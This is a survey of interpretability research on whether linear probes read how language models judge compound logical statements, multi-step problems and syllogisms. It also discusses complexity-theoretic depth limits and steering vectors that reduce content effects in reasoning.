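Mixing "and" and "or" statements in one test is a weak way to rule out that a probe relies on the sum $a+b$. The sum alone can't classify the mixture, since "Paris is in France and Rome is in Spain" is false while the same parts joined by "or" make a true statement. But the hidden state probably also records which connective the sentence contains. If $o$ is 1 for "or" and 0 for "and", then $a+b+o$ exceeds 1.5 for exactly the true statements of both kinds. A linear probe trained on the mixture can therefore classify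 everything correctly even if the model doesn't compute the truth of the whole statement. The mixture is more informative for a probe trained only on single facts, because its training gave it no way to learn a weight for the connective.

Statements of the form "exactly one of these two claims is true" (XOR) provide a better control, because a linear probe can't compute XOR from the separate truth values $a$ and $b$. AUROC makes the result easy to interpret, because every weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 when the four combinations are equally common. With weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the sum is $w_1$ or $w_2$ for true statements and 0 or $w_1+w_2$ for false ones. Both pairs have the same midpoint, so true statements outrank false ones as often as the reverse.

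Even so, a probe trained on "exactly one of" statements could succeed by detecting an XOR that the model doesn't use. Marks found that apparently useless XORs were readable in LLaMA-2-13B, and Newgas showed how a network could produce them as a by-product of other computations. A probe trained only on single facts would provide stronger evidence if it gave high scores to true "exactly one of" statements and low scores to false ones. Its training wouldn't reward detecting a by-product XOR, so success would suggest that the model represents the truth of the whole statement in the same way as the truth of a single fact.

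None of the comparisons above includes this test. Poulis and colleagues came closest, but their two-city statements, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", amount to "and" statements. A probe trained on these statements had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five cities, while one trained on the five-city lists reached 0.82. But counting across five cities is harder than combining two claims, so the poor transfer doesn't show that the model can't combine two claims.

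### Why "or" might be harder

The most common explanation is that "or" is ambiguous. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026) notes that people usually understand "Would you like coffee or tea?" as a choice of one, while logic and mathematics use the inclusive "or". The templates in these experiments also begin with "either", which may encourage the exclusive reading. A model that uses this reading will treat a statement with two true parts as false, while the researchers label it true. The researcher who tested CCS blamed this ambiguity for the poor results on "or".

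The ambiguity between inclusive and exclusive "or" can't explain the gap that Bao and colleagues found. On all three of the weaker topics, at most one part of an "or" statement can be true, so the two readings always give the same truth value. They can differ only on general facts, where probes did not do notably worse on "or" statements. Even there, both parts are true in only about 9% of statements, so a probe that followed the exclusive reading perfectly would still be about 91% accurate. The ambiguity may matter more for TruthfulQA, where a question can have several correct answers. But probes trained on labelled data were 97% accurate on those "or" answers, so the ambiguity didn't prevent a linear probe from reading the inclusive truth value.

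Class balance explains little of the gap either. When the parts are independent, the "or" data set mirrors the "and" data set with true and false swapped, so a noisy sum of the parts' truth values separates true from false statements equally well in both. The one-subject "or" statements are slightly harder to separate because no true statement has two true parts. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the AUROC is 0.76 for these statements and 0.79 for "and" statements. This difference of 0.03 seems too small to account for a notable gap.

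Another possible reason is that such sentences are rare. Someone who knows that Malacca is in Malaysia has little reason to write that it is in Malaysia or Vietnam, so training text may contain few "or" statements by people who know which part is true. None of these studies measured how often such sentences occur in training text. Rarity also wouldn't explain why "or" was notably weaker for chemical symbols but not for cities, since statements on both topics have the same artificial form.

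Models may also process "or" differently from formal logic, in which "A or B" and "B or A" are equivalent. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) studied sentences that list the same option twice and found that language models were strongly sensitive to the order of the options. It traced this to induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of a word and copy what followed it. These heads match patterns in the wording, so they can respond differently to logically equivalent sentences. In the version that Bao and colleagues used, the one-subject "or" statements also contain repetition, because they repeat the subject in full instead of using "it". Whether induction heads affect the truth signal in those statements is unknown.

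### Learning "and" and "or" from form alone

In an earlier experiment, Traylor, Feiman and Pavlick (2021, *AND does not mean OR*) tested whether a language model can learn the difference between "and" and "or" from text alone. This could be hard because the words occur in similar positions, and a model has no direct access to the situations that make sentences true. They trained small models on formulas of propositional logic, such as $(A \wedge (\neg B))$, which means "A and not B". The formulas used 5,000 variables and five interchangeable symbols for each of "and", "or" and "not". A model that had learned what the symbols mean should represent the five "and" symbols as similar to each other and different from the five "or" symbols.

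They generated four collections of 100,000 training formulas, each based on a different assumption about what people write:

| Collection | Which formulas it contains |
|---|---|
| Syntactic | Any grammatically correct formula |
| Truthful | Only formulas that could be true in some situation |
| Informative | The shortest formula that is true in two chosen situations and false in two others |
| Grounded | Formulas that could be true, each followed by truth values for its variables |

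In the first collection, "and" and "or" occur in the same positions, so almost nothing in the text distinguishes them. The second leaves out contradictions such as $(A \wedge (\neg A))$ but keeps $(A \vee (\neg A))$, "A or not A". This provides only a small clue, and a rare one, because few random formulas are contradictions. When a medium-sized transformer trained on the first collection generated new formulas, 91.3% were grammatical and 90.6% could be true, so very few were contradictions even though that collection doesn't exclude them.

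Traylor and colleagues then examined each symbol's embedding, the vector a model assigns to a token before processing its context. They picked one example each of "and", "or" and "not" and classified the other 12 symbols by which example they most resembled. Guessing would give 33% accuracy. A model that recognised "not" but couldn't tell "and" from "or" would average about 67%.

Nearly all the models separated "not" from "and" and "or". This probably reflects grammar more than meaning, since "not" applies to one formula while "and" and "or" join two. Most models did not reliably separate "and" from "or". Only a small transformer with 311,000 parameters did so perfectly, and only when trained on the grounded collection. Results were generally worst for the syntactic collection and best for the grounded one. Transformers also did better with truthful formulas than with merely grammatical ones,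 so they may have used the absence of contradictions as a clue.

These models were thousands of times smaller than the ones in the probing studies, and they learned from artificial formulas instead of ordinary language. Traylor and colleagues also point out that a model could represent the difference between "and" and "or" in later layers. This would be impossible if the two words had identical embeddings, but later layers might be able to use a difference too small to affect which symbols have the most similar embeddings.

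## What happens when judging a statement takes several steps?

A linear probe can carry out one simple step itself, such as adding the truth values of two claims and applying a threshold. But to check "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13", a model has to work out 52 and 4, divide the first by the second, and compare the result with 13. Probes are much less accurate on multi-step statements like this than on single facts, and models often get multi-step problems wrong unless they can write out the steps.

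### Nine tasks of increasing difficulty

Poulis and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with six sets of statements about cities (F0 to F5) and three sets of equations (A1 to A3). They measured difficulty by the number of operations needed to check a statement. All the city tasks use the same kind of fact, so low scores on the harder ones are unlikely to be due to missing knowledge. In the false equations, the stated answer is 1 to 10 too high or too low.

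| Task | Example | When a probe can read the truth value | Variance along the truth direction, layer 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F0 | The city of Paris is in France. | Almost perfectly from layer 4 | 17.0% |
| F1 | The city of Paris is not in Australia. | Early to middle layers | 13.6% |
| F2 | Two city facts joined by "both … and", such as Paris being in France and Dortmund in Germany | Early to middle layers | 29.3% |
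| F3 | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. | Early to middle layers | 3.3% |
| F4 | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. | Late layers, AUROC up to about 0.82 | 1.1% |
| F5 | A list of six cities, with the claim that exactly 2 are in Germany and 1 is in Greece | Late layers, imperfectly | 1.1% |
| A1 | 37 + 15 = 52. | AUROC about 0.65 at layer 12, high by layer 25 | 1.0% |
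| A2 | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48. | Late layers, with much overlap at layer 25 | 0.7% |
| A3 | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13. | Late layers, with more overlap at layer 25 | 0.5% |

The last column gives the share of all variation in the hidden states that lies along the probe's direction. This share is larger for simple city statements than for equations and longer lists, where it is small. Truth can still be read from the hidden states when the share is small. At layer 25, for example, true and false A1 equations separate clearly although the truth direction accounts for only 1% of the variance.

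### Why three cities are harder than two

F3's two-city statements amount to "and" statements, so the model can judge them without the counting they appear to require. Their truth value becomes readable at about the same depth as that of F0 to F2, which suggests that the model uses this shortcut.

Poulis and colleagues then varied the length of the list. The AUROC fell from almost 1 with two cities towards 0.8 with three, and changed little with four or five. They attribute the drop to the need for genuine counting.

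The limits of linear probes suggest another explanation. Suppose the hidden state holds the number of listed cities that are in the named country, and the statement says "exactly 2":

| Cities in the country | List of two | List of three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | false | false |
| 1 | false | false |
| 2 | true | true |
| 3 | – | false |

A list of three is the shortest for which a linear probe can't do the last step. A threshold of 1.5 separates true from false for a list of two, but for a list of three the true case lies between false ones, so no single threshold works, as with XOR. The model itself has to compute something nonlinear, such as a number that is 1 only when all three cities match.

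This would also explain why two-city probes transfer poorly to five-city lists (0.57, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on those lists). A two-city probe could learn that a statement is more likely to be true when more cities match, but that rule helps little when the stated number varies.

Statements such as "At least 2 of the following cities are in France" would help separate the two explanations. Judging them requires counting, but a single threshold on the count can classify them as true or false. Poulis and colleagues did not test any such statements.

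Judging an equation also requires checking whether two numbers are equal. The stated answer minus the correct answer is zero for true equations and can be positive or negative for false ones. If the errors are evenly balanced, a probe that used only this difference would have an AUROC of 0.5, so the high score on one-operation equations suggests that the model has compared the two numbers itself. This score is therefore better evidence of a computed truth value than a high score on "and" statements. The same probe, trained only on equations, averaged 0.96 on F0 to F2 at layer 25, so the outcome of a calculation and the truth of a fact about a city seem to share a direction in this model.

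The model can check for equality in one-operation equations, so that check can't be the whole difficulty. Performance falls when the model has to produce an intermediate result first. Probes trained on one operation did much worse on two and worse still on three, and probes trained on two operations stayed below 0.65 on three. Poulis and colleagues also found the limit on the city tasks in the three other models they tested.

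The researchers caution that harder statements are also longer, so length may explain part of the decline. They also note that their probes are linear and read only the final token, so the probes could miss a truth value that is stored nonlinearly or spread over several tokens.

They also did not check what the model would have answered, so a low score could mean that the model had no correct answer to represent. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) found that the same model solved only 0.4% of the problems in a multi-step arithmetic benchmark when it had to answer immediately. Those problems ask for a number instead of a true-or-false judgment, but this suggests that the model may often have no correct answer for a probe to find.

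### Asking the model to judge

The scores so far come from statements presented on their own. Poulis and colleagues also put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, then read the hidden state at the colon.

Including a question in the prompt changed the truth direction. In the early and middle layers, directions found with and without the question had little in common, and for F0 to F2 they were almost at right angles. Directions found with differently worded questions were very similar. A probe trained on bare statements could therefore fail when the prompt contained a question. Its performance dropped sharply at particular layers for F0 and F1, and was consistently much worse for F3 to F5. Probes for equations were less affected.

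Asking for a judgement also made probes for equations transfer better to city facts. For probes trained on one operation, the average AUROC on F0 to F2 rose from 0.96 to 1.0. Probes trained on two operations transferred only weakly without the question but averaged 0.96 with the question. Even with the question, transfer to the harder F3 to F5 tasks stayed low, and probes for three-operation equations scored just 0.59 on new equations of the same kind. For some tasks, especially F3, the truth value became readable only in later layers than it did without the question.

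A likely reason for the better transfer is that the model has to begin its answer right after the colon. The hidden state there should reflect the coming verdict, whatever the statement is about. Control prompts support this explanation:

- Without "Answer" at the end, the directions were close to those for bare statements.
- With "Answer:" but an irrelevant opening, such as "Green table running bright.", the directions changed less than with a question, and transfer did not improve.
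- Replacing the colon with a full stop made almost no difference.

The improvement therefore seems to require both the question and the cue to answer. This also makes the probes harder to interpret, because a probe at that position may be detecting whether the model is about to write "Yes" or "No".

### One formula, layer by layer

A model has a fixed number of layers, but a statement can contain any number of nested parts. Take eight claims combined as

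$$\big((A \wedge B) \vee (C \wedge D)\big) \wedge \big((E \wedge F) \vee (G \wedge H)\big)$$

where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\vee$ means "or". Suppose that A, C, D, F and G are true and the other three are false. A transformer layer could evaluate one level of this formula. Attention brings two truth values $x$ and $y$ to the same token, and the feed-forward network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y-1)$ for "and" or $x+y-\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y-1)$ for "or".

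| Stage | Truth values available |
|---|---|
| Facts retrieved | A = 1, B = 0, C = 1, D = 1, E = 0, F = 1, G = 1, H = 0 |
| One layer later | A∧B = 0, C∧D = 1, E∧F = 0, G∧H = 0 |
| Two layers later | left half = 1, right half = 0 |
| Three layers later | whole formula = 0 |

Each layer halves the number of values, so a balanced formula with $n$ claims takes $\log_2 n$ layers. Twenty layers would be enough for about a million claims.

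A linear probe could read the value of the whole formula one layer early, by adding the values of the two halves and applying a threshold, but it could not do so two layers early. At that stage there are four values, $p$, $q$, $r$ and $s$. The formula is true if only $p$ and $r$ are true, or only $q$ and $s$, but false if only $p$ and $q$ are true, or only $r$ and $s$. Whatever weights the probe uses, the scores of the two true cases have the same sum as the scores of the two false cases, so the true cases can't both score above a threshold while the false cases both score below it.

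Even so, a probe with well-chosen weights could classify 15 of the 16 combinations of $p$, $q$, $r$ and $s$ correctly. High accuracy on nested statements is therefore weak evidence that the model has evaluated them, unless the test includes enough of the combinations that such a probe gets wrong.

A model with enough layers also has to learn the right steps. In *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks*, Langedijk, Jumelet and Zuidema (2025) trained transformers with about 1.8 million parameters to find truth values that make a formula true. The models solved at least 87% of ordinary test formulas. Langedijk and colleagues then removed some combinations from the training data, such as "not" applied to an "or" formula. The models handled most new combinations, but standard transformers failed when "not" applied to an operator it had never been paired with in training,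 even in the simplest formulas. They seemed to have learned a separate rule for each pairing instead of a general rule for "not".

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Complexity theory gives a more general reason to expect a limit. It describes computations as circuits of simple gates. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. Two classes of problem matter here, and both allow the circuit's size to grow only as a fixed power of the input length:

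- $TC^0$ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve. A gate can take any number of inputs, and the allowed gates include "majority", which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1.
- $NC^1$ contains the problems that circuits can solve when their depth grows with the logarithm of the input length and each gate takes at most two inputs.

Everything in $TC^0$ is also in $NC^1$. Samuel Buss proved in 1987 that evaluating arbitrary Boolean formulas is complete for $NC^1$, meaning that the problem is in $NC^1$ and every other problem in the class can be translated into it by a very simple procedure. So if constant-depth circuits could evaluate all formulas, the two classes would be the same. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) mentions another complete problem, working out the combined effect of a sequence of rearrangements of five objects.

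*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) restates a theorem by Merrill and Sabharwal that a $TC^0$ circuit family can compute the result of a single pass through a transformer with a fixed number of layers and $O(\log n)$ bits of numerical precision for an input of length $n$. If $TC^0$ and $NC^1$ differ, no such transformer can correctly evaluate formulas of every length in one pass.

Most researchers believe that $TC^0$ and $NC^1$ differ, but *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) notes that nobody has proved it. The question was still open in June 2026, when *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) described proving strong limits on general $TC^0$ circuits as a central open problem. In November 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic released a computer-checked proof that VP and VNP, two classes of polynomials, differ.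 That result concerns circuits that add and multiply, and it doesn't separate $TC^0$ from $NC^1$.

The results also depend on the assumed precision. In *Encoder–Decoder Transformers*, Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2026) studied models with fixed precision and no information about word order. The output of these models depends only on how many times each token occurs, counted up to some maximum. They can check whether a text contains exactly five copies of a token, but not whether it contains more of one token than of another. They also could not distinguish "A and not B" from "B and not A". Real language models do receive information about word order, so this limit doesn't apply directly to them.

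With more layers, a model runs into this problem only at longer formulas. If the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the formula's length, a model can evaluate balanced formulas of any size. Lopsided formulas, such as "A and (B or (C and …))", need one layer per level of nesting if the model works from the inside out. Every lopsided formula has an equivalent of logarithmic depth, but a model would have to learn to use that structure.

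The theory doesn't explain why probes do worse on three cities than on two. $TC^0$ circuits can count with one layer of majority gates, and they can also add or multiply two numbers. An 8-billion-parameter model should be large enough for such short computations. The probe results for F4 and A2 therefore seem to reflect what the model learned in training rather than a limit of its architecture.

### Models trained with different numbers of layers

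In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) trained small models from scratch to test the effect of logical depth. Each problem contains some facts and some rules such as "if these premises hold, then so does this conclusion", and the model must judge whether a further claim follows. For example, the facts might be claims 0 and 2, with the rules "if 0 and 2, then 4" and "if 4, then 3". Claim 3 follows after two steps, so the problem has a logical depth of two.

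The standard model has 8 layers and hidden states with 256 entries. The training problems had at most 30 different claims and a logical depth of up to six. Vompa and Tammet made three changes to discourage shortcuts:

- They added pairs of nearly identical problems with opposite answers. In the original random problems, the number of times the queried claim appeared had a correlation of 0.43 with the answer. The added problems reduced this to 0.08.
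- They let every token in the problem receive information from every other token, including later ones. Ordinary language models can't do this.
- They trained each model both to answer immediately and to write out a derivation, but hid the derivation from the part that produced the immediate answer.

They then tested the models on problems with a different structure, built in levels instead of at random:

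| Layers | Immediate answer, depth up to 6 | Written derivation, depth up to 6 | Immediate answer, depth 7–12 | Written derivation, depth 7–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.7% | 97.4% | 62.7% | 87.1% |
| 16 | 96.6% | 98.7% | 60.3% | 83.5% |
| 32 | 99.6% | 99.8% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 100.0% | 81.8% | 98.3% |
| 128 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 93.2% | 98.3% |

For problems no deeper than those in training, adding layers almost eliminated the advantage of writing out the steps. With 48 or more layers, the accuracy of immediate answers was within one percentage point of that of written derivations at each of these depths. Adding attention heads to each layer helped less. The best 8-layer model had 11 heads per layer and was 93.0% accurate. On problems deeper than those in training, written derivations were still more accurate than immediate answers, even with 128 layers.

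Extra layers helped only when the models also learned to write derivations. Without that training, models with 8, 16 and 32 layers were 65.6%, 53.9% and 61.6% accurate on the problems up to depth six. A network can therefore be deep enough to solve a problem in one pass and still not learn how from ordinary training on answers.

Vompa and Tammet also looked for intermediate conclusions inside the models, using a probe that needed no separate training. They rotated each layer's hidden states to align with those of the final layer, then applied the weights that the model uses to choose between "provable" and "unprovable". They did this at every token of the problem and compared the results with those of a logic solver. The probe was better at identifying which intermediate claims were provable in deeper models. This is consistent with the models working forward from the facts and marking each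 new conclusion, but Vompa and Tammet did not alter the hidden states to test whether the models use them.

A model that works forward one step per layer needs six layers for a problem of depth six. It can use fewer layers by merging rules. From "if A then B", "if B then C", "if C then D" and "if D then E", one layer can derive "if A then C" and "if C then E", and the next can derive "if A then E". A chain of $\delta$ steps then takes about $\log_2\delta$ layers. But merged rules accumulate premises when the original rules have more than one, and the number of possible mergers can grow exponentially.

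The models seem to use both methods. On depth-six problems from the random generator, a four-layer model was 92% accurate when every rule had one premise, even though four layers are too few to work through the problem one step at a time. With three premises per rule, its accuracy was 60%, compared with 81% for an eight-layer model.

Neither method explains all the results. A model that took one step per layer should not need 48 layers for problems of depth six, and a model that merged rules would skip the intermediate conclusions that the probe detected. Vompa and Tammet suggest that the models learn a method between the two. Their evidence comes from tiny models and artificial problems in which special input vectors mark each token as a fact, premise or conclusion, so the layer counts don't apply to language models.

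### Immediate answers and written reasoning

When a language model writes out its reasoning, each new token becomes part of the input for the next pass. The model can write down an intermediate result and use it in later passes, so the number of steps it can take in sequence grows with the length of the text and can exceed the limit on a single pass.

Mehrafarin and Konstas measured the benefit on 25 tasks. In one, Boolean Expressions, the model evaluates expressions such as "not (True) and (True)". In another, Web of Lies, each person says whether another tells the truth, and the model has to work out whether the last person does.

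| Task | Model | Immediate answer | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean Expressions | LLaMA 3.1 8B | 58% | 84% |
| Boolean Expressions | Qwen 2.5 7B | 72% | 95% |
| Web of Lies | LLaMA 3.1 8B | 51% | 92% |
| Web of Lies | Qwen 2.5 7B | 58% | 95% |

These problems require no knowledge of the world, because the prompt contains every truth value the model needs. Errors in immediate answers must therefore come from combining those values or turning the result into an answer. On Web of Lies, LLaMA's immediate answers were about as accurate as guessing.

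Larger models had similar trouble. Vompa and Tammet gave their deduction problems to open-weight language models with about 30 billion parameters. On problems built in levels, models that answered immediately did no better than guessing once the logical depth reached two. When Qwen 3 30B wrote out its reasoning, it was more than 90% accurate up to a depth of six.

Mehrafarin and Konstas then asked what the hidden states from written reasoning contain. They copied these states, one at a time, into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. On average, 17% of the states from LLaMA and 28% of those from Qwen led to the correct answer. A linear probe could predict which states would do so, with an average AUROC of 0.84 for LLaMA and 0.80 for Qwen.

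Next, they built a direction for each question by taking the average of the states that worked and subtracting half the average of those that did not. They rotated the last hidden state of the immediate-answer prompt to point along this direction. Across all 25 tasks, LLaMA's accuracy rose from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% for written reasoning. On Boolean Expressions, the model wrote only about three tokens per question.

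This doesn't show that the model could have evaluated the expressions in one pass, because Mehrafarin and Konstas used the correct answers to decide which states had worked, and the states came from reasoning the model had already written. For a true-or-false question, such a direction may do little more than supply the correct answer. Two other results fit this interpretation. Using an average direction for each task left LLaMA's accuracy at 46%, and trying to predict each question's direction from the prompt alone didn't improve accuracy either.

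Written reasoning also has limits. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) tested eight models that reason in writing before they answer. Prolog is a programming language for logic, in which "p(X,Y) :- q(Y,X), s(X)." means that p holds for X and Y if q holds for Y and X, and s holds for X. The problems required up to 22 levels of reasoning, and half of the queries were provable. A standard Prolog program solved even the largest problems in half a second.

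All eight models did very well on shallow problems, but most had close to chance accuracy beyond depth 10. GPT-5.5, the best of them, was 67% accurate at depth 20, though stronger models have appeared since. Many models answered "unprovable" more often as the problems got deeper. Some correct answers had the wrong justification. At depth 22, GPT-5.5 correctly called 84 queries unprovable, but its reasoning summary identified the missing fact in only 34 of these cases.

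Deeper problems were also much longer, with a median of 62,000 tokens at depth 22. This is the same confound that Poulis and colleagues acknowledge in their own tasks. To separate depth from length, Al-Negheimish and colleagues asked four open-weight models questions of different depths about the same programs:

| Depth | Accuracy when length grows with depth | Median tokens | Accuracy at a fixed length | Median tokens |
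|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 133 | 85.5% | 2,604 |
| 4 | 97.8% | 351 | 77.3% | 2,604 |
| 10 | 69.8% | 2,543 | 68.3% | 2,604 |

Greater length and greater depth each reduced accuracy. From depth 0 to depth 10, accuracy fell by 17 percentage points when length was fixed and by 29 when length also grew. Probing studies could use the same design by asking about two, three or five cities from a list of constant length.

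## Do models keep logical validity apart from factual truth?

Abstract deduction problems can't show whether a model confuses a valid argument with a true conclusion, because a claim such as "p(X,Y)" is neither true nor false in the real world. Syllogisms about familiar things can. A syllogism has two premises and a conclusion, each relating two categories with "all", "some" or "no". Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, give an example of each possible combination:

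| | True conclusion | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All labradors are canines. All labradors are dogs. So some dogs are canines. | All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. So some dogs are cats. |
| Invalid | No dogs are cats. No canines are cats. So some dogs are canines. | All dogs are labradors. Some labradors are not canines. So no dogs are canines. |

The argument that some dogs are cats is valid, on the usual assumption that at least one canine exists. The premises imply that this canine is both a cat and a dog, so some dog is a cat. The first premise and the conclusion are false, but anyone who accepts both premises has to accept the conclusion.

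The argument that some dogs are canines is invalid even though its premises and conclusion are all true, because the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. The same form would "prove" that some dogs are ships, since no dogs are cats and no ships are cats. A model that judged arguments by their conclusions would misjudge this argument and the valid one with a false conclusion, but get the other two right.

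### How often models confuse the two

People make this mistake too, and psychologists call it a content effect. To measure it in language models, Bertolazzi and colleagues built 1,280 syllogisms from the 64 possible pairs of premises, 27 of which support a valid conclusion. They filled in each pair with ten sets of nested categories, such as labradors, dogs and canines, and used each set twice, once with a true conclusion and once with a false one. They then asked ten models with 4 to 32 billion parameters to label each syllogism "valid" or "invalid", either immediately or after written reasoning.

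Their measure compares accuracy $A$ on the four kinds of argument, where "true" and "false" refer to the conclusion:

$$\mathrm{CE}=\tfrac12\Big[\big(A_{\text{valid, true}}-A_{\text{valid, false}}\big)+\big(A_{\text{invalid, false}}-A_{\text{invalid, true}}\big)\Big]$$

The content effect is 0 if the truth of the conclusion makes no difference to accuracy, and 1 if the model judges by nothing else. Qwen2.5-32B had these accuracies on the test arguments:

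| Argument | Conclusion | Immediate answer | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | true | 100.00% | 98.67% |
| Valid | false | 60.92% | 93.10% |
| Invalid | true | 67.50% | 86.64% |
| Invalid | false | 98.04% | 100.00% |

For immediate answers, the content effect is

$$\tfrac12\big[(1.0000-0.6092)+(0.9804-0.6750)\big]=0.348$$

For written reasoning, the same calculation gives 0.095, which the paper's main results list as 0.096. The model was almost always right when validity and truth agreed, so nearly all its errors came from the two kinds of argument where they conflict.

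The other models had the same bias to different degrees:

| Model | Content effect, immediate | Accuracy, immediate | Content effect, written | Accuracy, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.418 | 75.7% | 0.147 | 89.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.361 | 77.5% | 0.072 | 94.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.348 | 81.6% | 0.095 | 94.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.194 | 80.6% | 0.003 | 97.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.218 | 86.0% | 0.014 | 96.3% |
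| Qwen3-14B | 0.213 | 86.5% | 0.017 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.063 | 90.9% | 0.064 | 95.6% |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.213 | 81.0% | 0.104 | 89.3% |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.129 | 86.7% | −0.006 | 94.7% |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.182 | 87.3% | 0.021 | 97.5% |

Written reasoning reduced the content effect in every model except Qwen3-32B, which already showed little of it. Qwen2.5-7B did worst, accepting only 29% of the valid arguments with false conclusions when it answered immediately.

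A measure of how much content affects a model's judgments of validity can also pick up a bias toward answering "invalid". Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models and subtracted their accuracy on arguments where validity and believability conflict from their accuracy where the two agree. The difference was 46.9 percentage points for Llama 3.2 3B and 31.6 for Llama 3.3 70B. But their 160 syllogisms include versions with invented words such as "blargs", and they group the conclusions of these with the unbelievable ones. Their totals imply that 64 of the 82 "agreeing" arguments are invalid, while 58 of the 78 "conflicting" ones are valid. A model that called every argument invalid would therefore show a difference of 52 points, even though content had no effect on its answers.

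Llama 3.2 3B recognised only 16% of the valid arguments, so much of its apparent bias may be a habit of answering "invalid". A model with that habit would have a content effect of 0 on Bertolazzi and colleagues' measure. The results for the strongest models are easier to interpret because they made few errors of any kind. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 98.6% accurate even on the conflicting arguments, only 1.4 points below its score on the others.

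### Similar directions for "valid" and "true"

Bertolazzi and colleagues then looked for a cause of the bias in the models' hidden states. They gave each model a second task, judging whether single statements taken from the syllogisms' conclusions were true. In every layer, they computed a validity vector and a plausibility vector from the hidden states at the last token before the answer. Each vector is the difference between two average states, as in mass-mean probing, but they grouped the states by the model's answers instead of the correct ones.

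To check that the vectors affect the answers, they added the validity vector when a model was going to answer "invalid" and subtracted it when the model was going to answer "valid". Similarly, they added the plausibility vector when the model was going to answer "false" and subtracted it when it was going to answer "true". Doing this in early layers changed almost no answers, while doing it in some late layers changed almost all of them.

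They compared the two vectors in layers where steering changed more than 75% of the answers. In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the average cosine similarity was between 0.48 and 0.64. As controls, they computed vectors for two unrelated tasks: telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and telling broader terms from narrower ones. The cosine similarities between these control vectors and the validity vector ranged from −0.17 to 0.13, so the original two vectors aren't similar just because both tasks have two possible answers. The second control used the same categories as the syllogisms, which makes shared vocabulary an unlikely explanation.

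Adding or subtracting the plausibility vector also reversed judgements of validity, and doing the same with the validity vector reversed judgements of truth. In nine of the ten models, steering at the most effective layer changed more than 75% of the answers. In the tenth, Qwen3-4B, it changed about half.

This result follows partly from the vectors' similarity. Adding the validity vector moves the average "invalid" state exactly to the average "valid" state. If the plausibility vector has the same length and a cosine of 0.6 with the validity vector, adding it covers 60% of that distance, which is enough to pass the midpoint. A vector with a cosine of 0.1 would cover only 10%. Steering therefore shows that whatever the two vectors share can affect the answers, but not that a model normally mistakes truth for validity.

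Bertolazzi and colleagues tested more directly whether models with more similar vectors have larger content effects. They fitted a regression to 57 combinations of model and prompt, excluding three others because the models had mostly skipped the reasoning that the prompt requested. An increase of 0.1 in cosine similarity went with an increase of about 0.056 in the content effect (coefficient 0.557, $p=0.017$). This estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.010 to 0.101, and the 57 combinations come from only ten models.

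Answering immediately, rather than reasoning in writing first, increased the content effect by a further 0.188 at the same level of similarity between the two vectors. The similarity did not differ significantly between the two conditions, so written reasoning must reduce the bias in some way other than by making the vectors less similar.

### Correcting the bias

Bertolazzi and colleagues also tried to remove the bias from immediate answers with a correction vector. They averaged all the hidden states from each task, subtracted the truth-task average from the validity-task average, and added 1.5 times the difference to the model's hidden states. This was meant to strengthen what is specific to judging arguments.

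| Model | Layer | Content effect before | Content effect after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 43 | 0.348 | 0.072 |
| Qwen3-14B | 26 | 0.213 | 0.043 |

Accuracy did not fall in either model, and in Qwen2.5-32B it barely changed, from 81.6% to 82.2%. The correction is the same for every argument, so it can't contain information about whether a particular one is valid. If later layers only took a weighted sum of the hidden state, the correction would make "valid" more likely for every argument or less likely for every argument. The large drop in bias without a loss of accuracy suggests that the correction changes how later layers use the information they receive. It isn't clear what that change is, since the two tasks also differ in their instructions and prompt length. Bertolazzi and colleagues chose the layer that gave the best combination of accuracy and content effect, which may make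 the correction look somewhat better than it would on new arguments.

*Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Valentino, Kim and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a model can hold information about validity even when it answers wrongly. The study used about 16,000 generated syllogisms and eight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Linear probes detected both validity and plausibility most accurately in the third quarter of the layers.

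In Llama 3.2 3B, adding the same steering vector for every argument did not help. Valentino and colleagues then compared the hidden state for each argument with those for labelled training arguments. If most of the nearest training arguments were valid, they steered the model towards "valid", and otherwise towards "invalid". Accuracy rose from 78% to 93%, and their own measure of the content effect fell from 17.5 to 4.0 points. This method relied heavily on the labelled examples, so the result doesn't show that the model could have judged validity as accurately without them. But the comparison could only work if the hidden states contained more information about validity than the model's answers did.

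### Are truths of logic like other truths?

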